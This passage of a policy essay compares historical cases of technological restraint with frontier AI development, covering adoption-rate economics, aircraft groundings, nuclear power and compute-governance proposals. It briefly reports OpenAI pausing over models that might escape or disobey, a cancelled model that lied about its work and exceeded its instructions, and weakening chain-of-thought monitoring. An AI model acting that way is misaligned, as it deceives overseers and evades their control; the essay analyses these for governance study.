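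Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers cannot easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on other people. Askell and colleagues do not assume that going first always brings a large advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that learning matters more than being first, companies have less reason to race. They can also agree on a minimum level of safety and keep competing on everything else.

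### Learning in the laboratory or through use

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI, even if society could control the pace. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that could make every sector of the economy grow faster but might turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does have them, some sectors will be unable to give it up. People become more confident that no disaster is coming as years pass without one, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

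In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using it could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

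In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly. They assume that it would do more damage in a disaster, and that a short delay sacrifices little when most of the gains lie far in the future. They also find that companies adopt too quickly because companies bear only part of the damage. The economists suggest taxing the technology's use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until people know more about it.

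*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much of this depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

The difference can reverse the right decision. In the earlier case where the harm is 75 per period and stops on withdrawal, raising the chance of danger to 20% gives the first period of use an expected loss of 5. If a laboratory test can reveal the danger, the developer should wait, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If only use can reveal it, waiting is worth 0 because the developer learns nothing, while deploying is worth −5 + 8 = 3. The developer should then accept an expected loss at first in order to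 learn.

The case for speed is weaker when adoption cannot be reversed. Someone who expects the technology to do more good than harm should then adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, in case it proves more harmful than expected. Someone who expects more harm than good might still try it on a small scale, if favorable evidence could change their mind.

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. They thought people can often investigate environmental harm without going ahead with development, which favours waiting. Solar geoengineering is an exception, since some of its effects can only be studied through outdoor releases. AI is a mixed case. Tests can reveal whether a model can write exploits, but, as Gans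 points out, it is hard to learn in a laboratory how millions of people will change their behaviour in response to a product.

A small-scale trial is an obvious compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to pay for learning without committing to full use. The original example had permanent harm of 150 and a 10% chance of danger. If a pilot at one-tenth scale does a tenth of the harm and reliably reveals the danger, the pilot is worth 1 − 1.5 + 9 = 8.5, almost as much as the perfect test.

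If a pilot at one-tenth scale reveals the danger only one time in ten, a good result is too little evidence to justify full deployment. Even a tiny pilot can cause the full harm if that harm can spread by itself, as with an escaped organism.

Developers can also use a delay to let others prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders get an AI system before its general release, and weighs the benefit of their head start against the drawbacks of delay and any harm in the meantime. It assumes that defenders who are not yet ready are equally likely to finish preparing at any moment. If they need six months on average, a two-month head start gives them only a 28% chance of being ready. Anthropic led OpenAI in hacking ability by roughly two months in the spring of 2026, so the speed of repairs mattered as much as the decision to withhold Claude Mythos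 Preview.

A developer that can take only one long pause must also decide when to take it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that postponing the pause can help only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated. Even then, the developer has less protection until the pause begins. This matters for OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds. Safety methods do become outdated, as the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring suggests, and this is a reason to keep some research time for later models. But it also means developers may reach a threshold with weaker tools than they have now.

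## Conditions that favoured or prevented restraint

Models can be used to work out when a developer ought to wait, but people do not always act on the results. The table compares the circumstances of eight cases in which somebody held back.

| Case | What was unknown | Who could stop | Rivals | Cost of stopping | Warning event | Exit condition | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
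| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Whether altered bacteria could escape and cause disease | Scientists, then their funder, the NIH | Many laboratories | Low | None | Hazards assessed or spread prevented | 7 months | Held, then gave way to rules |
| Heritable genome editing | Unintended damage and later effects | National governments | Several companies since 2025 | Low for most families | He Jiankui's experiment, 2018 | Proven safety and broad consensus | Since 2015 | Broken once |
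| Mirror bacteria | Whether they would spread and infect | Researchers and funders | Very few | Very low | None | Compelling evidence of safety | Since 2024 | Holding, but nobody can build one yet |
| Comet and 737 MAX | What had failed (Comet); how pilots would cope (MAX) | Aviation authorities | A few manufacturers | Very high | Two crashes each | Fault repaired and repair tested | 4 years; 20 months | Held until repaired |
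| Neural networks in flight controls | Behaviour in untested conditions | Aviation authorities | A few manufacturers | Low | None | An accepted standard of evidence | Ongoing | Holding |
| Solar geoengineering | Effects on rainfall and regional climates | Universities, launch companies, governments | Few | Low for any one country | None | An adequate scientific basis | Ongoing | Two experiments abandoned; small private releases |
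| Limited AI releases, 2019–2026 | How people would misuse the models | Developers | A few close rivals | Low to moderate | None | No strong sign of misuse (GPT-2); adequate safeguards (Mythos) | 9 months; 9 weeks | Held, then ended by the developers |
| OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release, 2026 | Whether models would escape or disobey | OpenAI | A few close rivals | Undisclosed | Attack on Hugging Face | Vague at first, then tested containment | 2 weeks; 11 days | Training resumed; one model cancelled |

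Restraint usually cost little, lasted only a short time, or both. Only the aircraft groundings were both long and very expensive, and in those cases an authority could compel everyone to stop.

### Who had the power to stop

What each actor stood to lose seems to have mattered more than how many actors there were. Biologists in laboratories around the world observed the moratorium of 1974, while the handful of companies able to train a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023 ignored the call for a six-month pause, even though agreement should be easier among a few actors than among many.

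An authority or funder can make up for a lack of trust, but only if it acts and the people it is trying to restrain depend on it. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but let it keep flying. Chinese guidelines prohibited He Jiankui's experiment, but he went ahead. Make Sunsets needs no research grant to launch its balloons, so funders cannot stop it by withholding one.

Restraint is also more likely when the people who decide do not profit from going ahead. According to AI Impacts, regulators can expect blame for approving something harmful, little credit for approving something good, and no penalty for blocking something useful. That makes them cautious, sometimes too cautious. The FAA is again an exception, since it earned nothing from sales of the MAX but still approved it. People with a stake in going ahead can also hold back, at least when they can carry on with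 the rest of their work. Paul Berg and Katarzyna Adamala gave up experiments of their own, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to sell.

Professional norms restrained most embryo researchers, but not He Jiankui. AI Impacts thinks norms are strongest when they support enforceable rules. For example, if Pfizer had defied regulators and deliberately infected vaccine volunteers, it would have lost its standing among doctors, and perhaps its business, on top of any fine.

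Public protest can add to this pressure. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest raised the chance of SCoPEx's cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, and the chance of Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 points. These are rough guesses, and Harrison, who had joined AI protests, spent only a few hours on each case. But Harrison plausibly attributes the success against SCoPEx to universities being more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily.

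Customer demand for safety helped in aviation, but Boeing was competing for those same customers when it kept pilot training for the MAX to a minimum. Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria had no customers, so restraint does not require such demand.

### Warnings, costs and ways out

Warning events led to the aircraft groundings and OpenAI's first pause, but in five of the eight cases people held back without a warning event. In aviation, one crash was not enough to bring about a grounding.

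Memorable disasters can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and opponents of deliberate infection in medical research cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events cause the opposition or merely give opponents a good example. People may also draw poor lessons from disasters. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

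The most common condition in the table is that restraint meant giving up little. Restraint can happen without this condition, as the MAX grounding shows. The condition does not guarantee restraint either, since He Jiankui edited embryos even though embryo screening gives most families a good alternative to editing.

An achievable condition for ending restraint matters most to people who want the technology. Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate once it knew what it had to repair. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria have set a condition that may be impossible to meet, and restraint is holding because hardly anyone wants to build them. A condition can also be too easy to meet, as BOAC's was when it returned the Comet to service in March 1954.

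### Nuclear power and vaccine trials

Most of the eight cases provide little evidence about whether people will give up something valuable. Jeffrey Heninger did two studies for AI Impacts in which he looked for stronger tests.

His study of nuclear power for AI Impacts found that countries with similar technology made very different choices. France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants in 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after Fukushima. Germany also decided to close its plants after Fukushima. The Japanese government has confirmed one radiation death from that accident. Closing half of Germany's plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a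 year from air pollution. It avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. To estimate the country's losses, Heninger supposed that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

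That $20 advantage is optimistic because it assumes that the United States could build reactors far more cheaply than it does now. South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the American cost. The comparison with coal has also become less relevant as American power companies have replaced much of their coal with natural gas. Replacing gas with nuclear power would save little money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

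Heninger's other study concerns human challenge trials. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease. This requires fewer people and takes about two months. About 38,000 people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials, but researchers did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

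The ordinary vaccine trials took four months, so Heninger estimates that challenge trials might have saved two months, according to AI Impacts. The pandemic is estimated to have cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there over 25 months. At the average rate, two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives a lower figure of 20,000 deaths.

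Even the lower figure may be too high. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he also writes that preparation takes at least eight months. The virus became known around the start of that year, so eight months of preparation and two of testing would have lasted until about November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Researchers could have saved more time by exposing volunteers to sick people, but this would have put the volunteers at greater risk.

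Ethics boards, which can stop research on human subjects, had little reason to hurry because, like regulators, they could expect more blame for mistakes than credit for successes.

It is unclear how strongly anyone was tempted to go ahead. Power companies cannot charge the public for cleaner air, so the health benefits of nuclear power give them little reason to build plants. In an AI Impacts study of vaccines, Heninger writes that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by finishing two months earlier, but AI Impacts doubts this in its summary because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. The nuclear and vaccine studies are therefore better evidence that a society can forgo a large benefit than that a company can forgo a large profit.

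Rich customers can weaken restraint by backing a technology they need. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names technology firms among the main backers of an American nuclear revival, because they need electricity for data centres. It warns that communities will not accept nuclear plants if they bear all the risks.

### Forgotten restraint and imaginary prudence

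Restraint may be more common than it looks, because people forget technologies that nobody built. Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog includes many obscure examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States abandoned a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications. Maas considers the list a low estimate, since it covers only cases with public records. He adds that people often misread a deliberate refusal, assuming that the technology would never have worked and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

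People can also mistake failure or expense for caution, which makes restraint look more common than it is. Several of Maas's examples had little to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because Americans thought petrol cars more masculine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven further types of possible restraint that the organisation has not investigated, including airships, which may simply have lost to aeroplanes.

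In American nuclear power, it can be hard to separate caution from cost as a reason for restraint. After Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, companies proposed more than 30 reactors. They soon dropped some of those planned for competitive electricity markets because analysts judged them too risky economically, according to the Cato Institute. The companies were avoiding a bad investment rather than acting out of caution about the technology, but safety rules had helped make reactors expensive.

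OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar doubt. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI might have dropped it for commercial reasons even if nobody had worried about safety.

These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so we cannot use a list of abandoned technologies to estimate how often people choose restraint. We would also need to count the times they went ahead.

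### Castle Bravo: going ahead on a wrong prediction

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted an explosion equal to five or six million tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), but the actual explosion was equal to 15 million tons.

The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with deuterium and releases energy. The designers assumed that the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but a fast neutron can split it, which produces tritium and frees another neutron. The extra tritium fuelled more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

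Lithium-7 is the usual explanation for the error, but simulations at Los Alamos in 2024 suggested that it contributed much less than people thought. The main cause may still be uncertain 70 years later.

A reassuring test also made the planners less careful about fallout. Before the first large thermonuclear test, in 1952, they knew so little about what would happen that they evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. Surprisingly little fallout came down. An official history, *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), explains that this result, together with budget cuts, persuaded them to plan the 1954 tests without evacuating nearby atolls. But Bravo's debris fell from the stratosphere much sooner than they expected, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation.

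Several conditions favoured restraint. Very few countries could build a thermonuclear bomb, one government controlled the Bravo test, and moving the islanders would have cost little compared with the test. But the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August, and some people in Washington believed that the future of the free world might depend on Bravo. Alvin Graves, who decided that the winds were acceptable, was also the operation's scientific director and therefore responsible for getting the results.

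Fallout from the accident also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. Within weeks, India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, but the United States continued with the rest of the series. A treaty moved tests underground nine years later, in 1963, largely because of concern about fallout, but countries could still develop new bombs.

### Frontier AI in late 2026

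Few companies can train frontier models, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them a warning, but most of the other conditions for restraint are weak or missing. Developers can train a model without certification from any authority, and the White House accord is voluntary. The people who decide whether to pause run companies that profit from going ahead. Many employees of leading laboratories want tools for slowing development but have not asked for a pause. Customers want honest and obedient agents but have less reason to pay for protection against harm to others. OpenAI ended its second pause with a clear test of its containment, but the limits it proposed for the whole industry still have no agreed threshold.

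Maas identified features that helped single actors hold back in the past: a long and uncertain path to the technology, no profitable products along the way, control by one institution, and public dislike. In 2022 he judged these to be absent or weaker in AI. His judgement still looks right, because AI companies now sell products at every stage.

AI may also require more complete restraint than earlier technologies did. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much nuclear waste. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, stopping most developers would not be enough.

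Governments could supply the missing authority to restrain AI, but perhaps not indefinitely. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how they might lose this ability. Barnett starts from a plan under which countries would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would also move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and check that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models, which would reduce the plan's drawbacks.

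The plan depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to look for very small groups of chips. Deleting the model would not solve this, because nobody can prove to a rival that no copies remain. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

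Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, new approaches to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without people. He considers six others difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. Governments could more easily undo the remaining four, which include companies' political influence and a refusal to accept inspections.

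Better training methods are a particular problem for any limit on computing because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in a little over six years. At the faster rate, that would happen in less than two years.

Some conditions still favour restraint in AI. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. The United States and China dominate both AI and international politics, so an agreement between them could bring in many other countries. Barnett also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The first steps he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring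 companies to report dangerous abilities, would not stop anyone from developing AI.

Harrison adds that a few very large companies build frontier AI, and governments can find and regulate them far more easily than the individual inventors who developed many earlier technologies. This weakens the comparison pessimists often make with electricity or the printing press, which spread despite attempts to stop them. Even if every useful technology spreads eventually, a delay of some years might be valuable.

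Nuclear history is less encouraging about how quickly rivals reach agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both countries were vulnerable to each other's weapons. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same objection. AI is also harder to detect than nuclear material and has far more civilian uses.

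Barnett warns that governments may not notice when they lose the ability to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. Some existing models may be close to meeting this broad definition, since AI agents can do some of a skilled researcher's work.

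Companies seem unlikely to hold back for long on their own. OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks, but no AI company has accepted a stop as long as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Governments are better placed to impose a long stop while the chips remain concentrated. To keep that option, they would have to start tracking chips and agreeing on inspections before they were sure these measures were needed, which is hard to justify when the technology is poorly understood.
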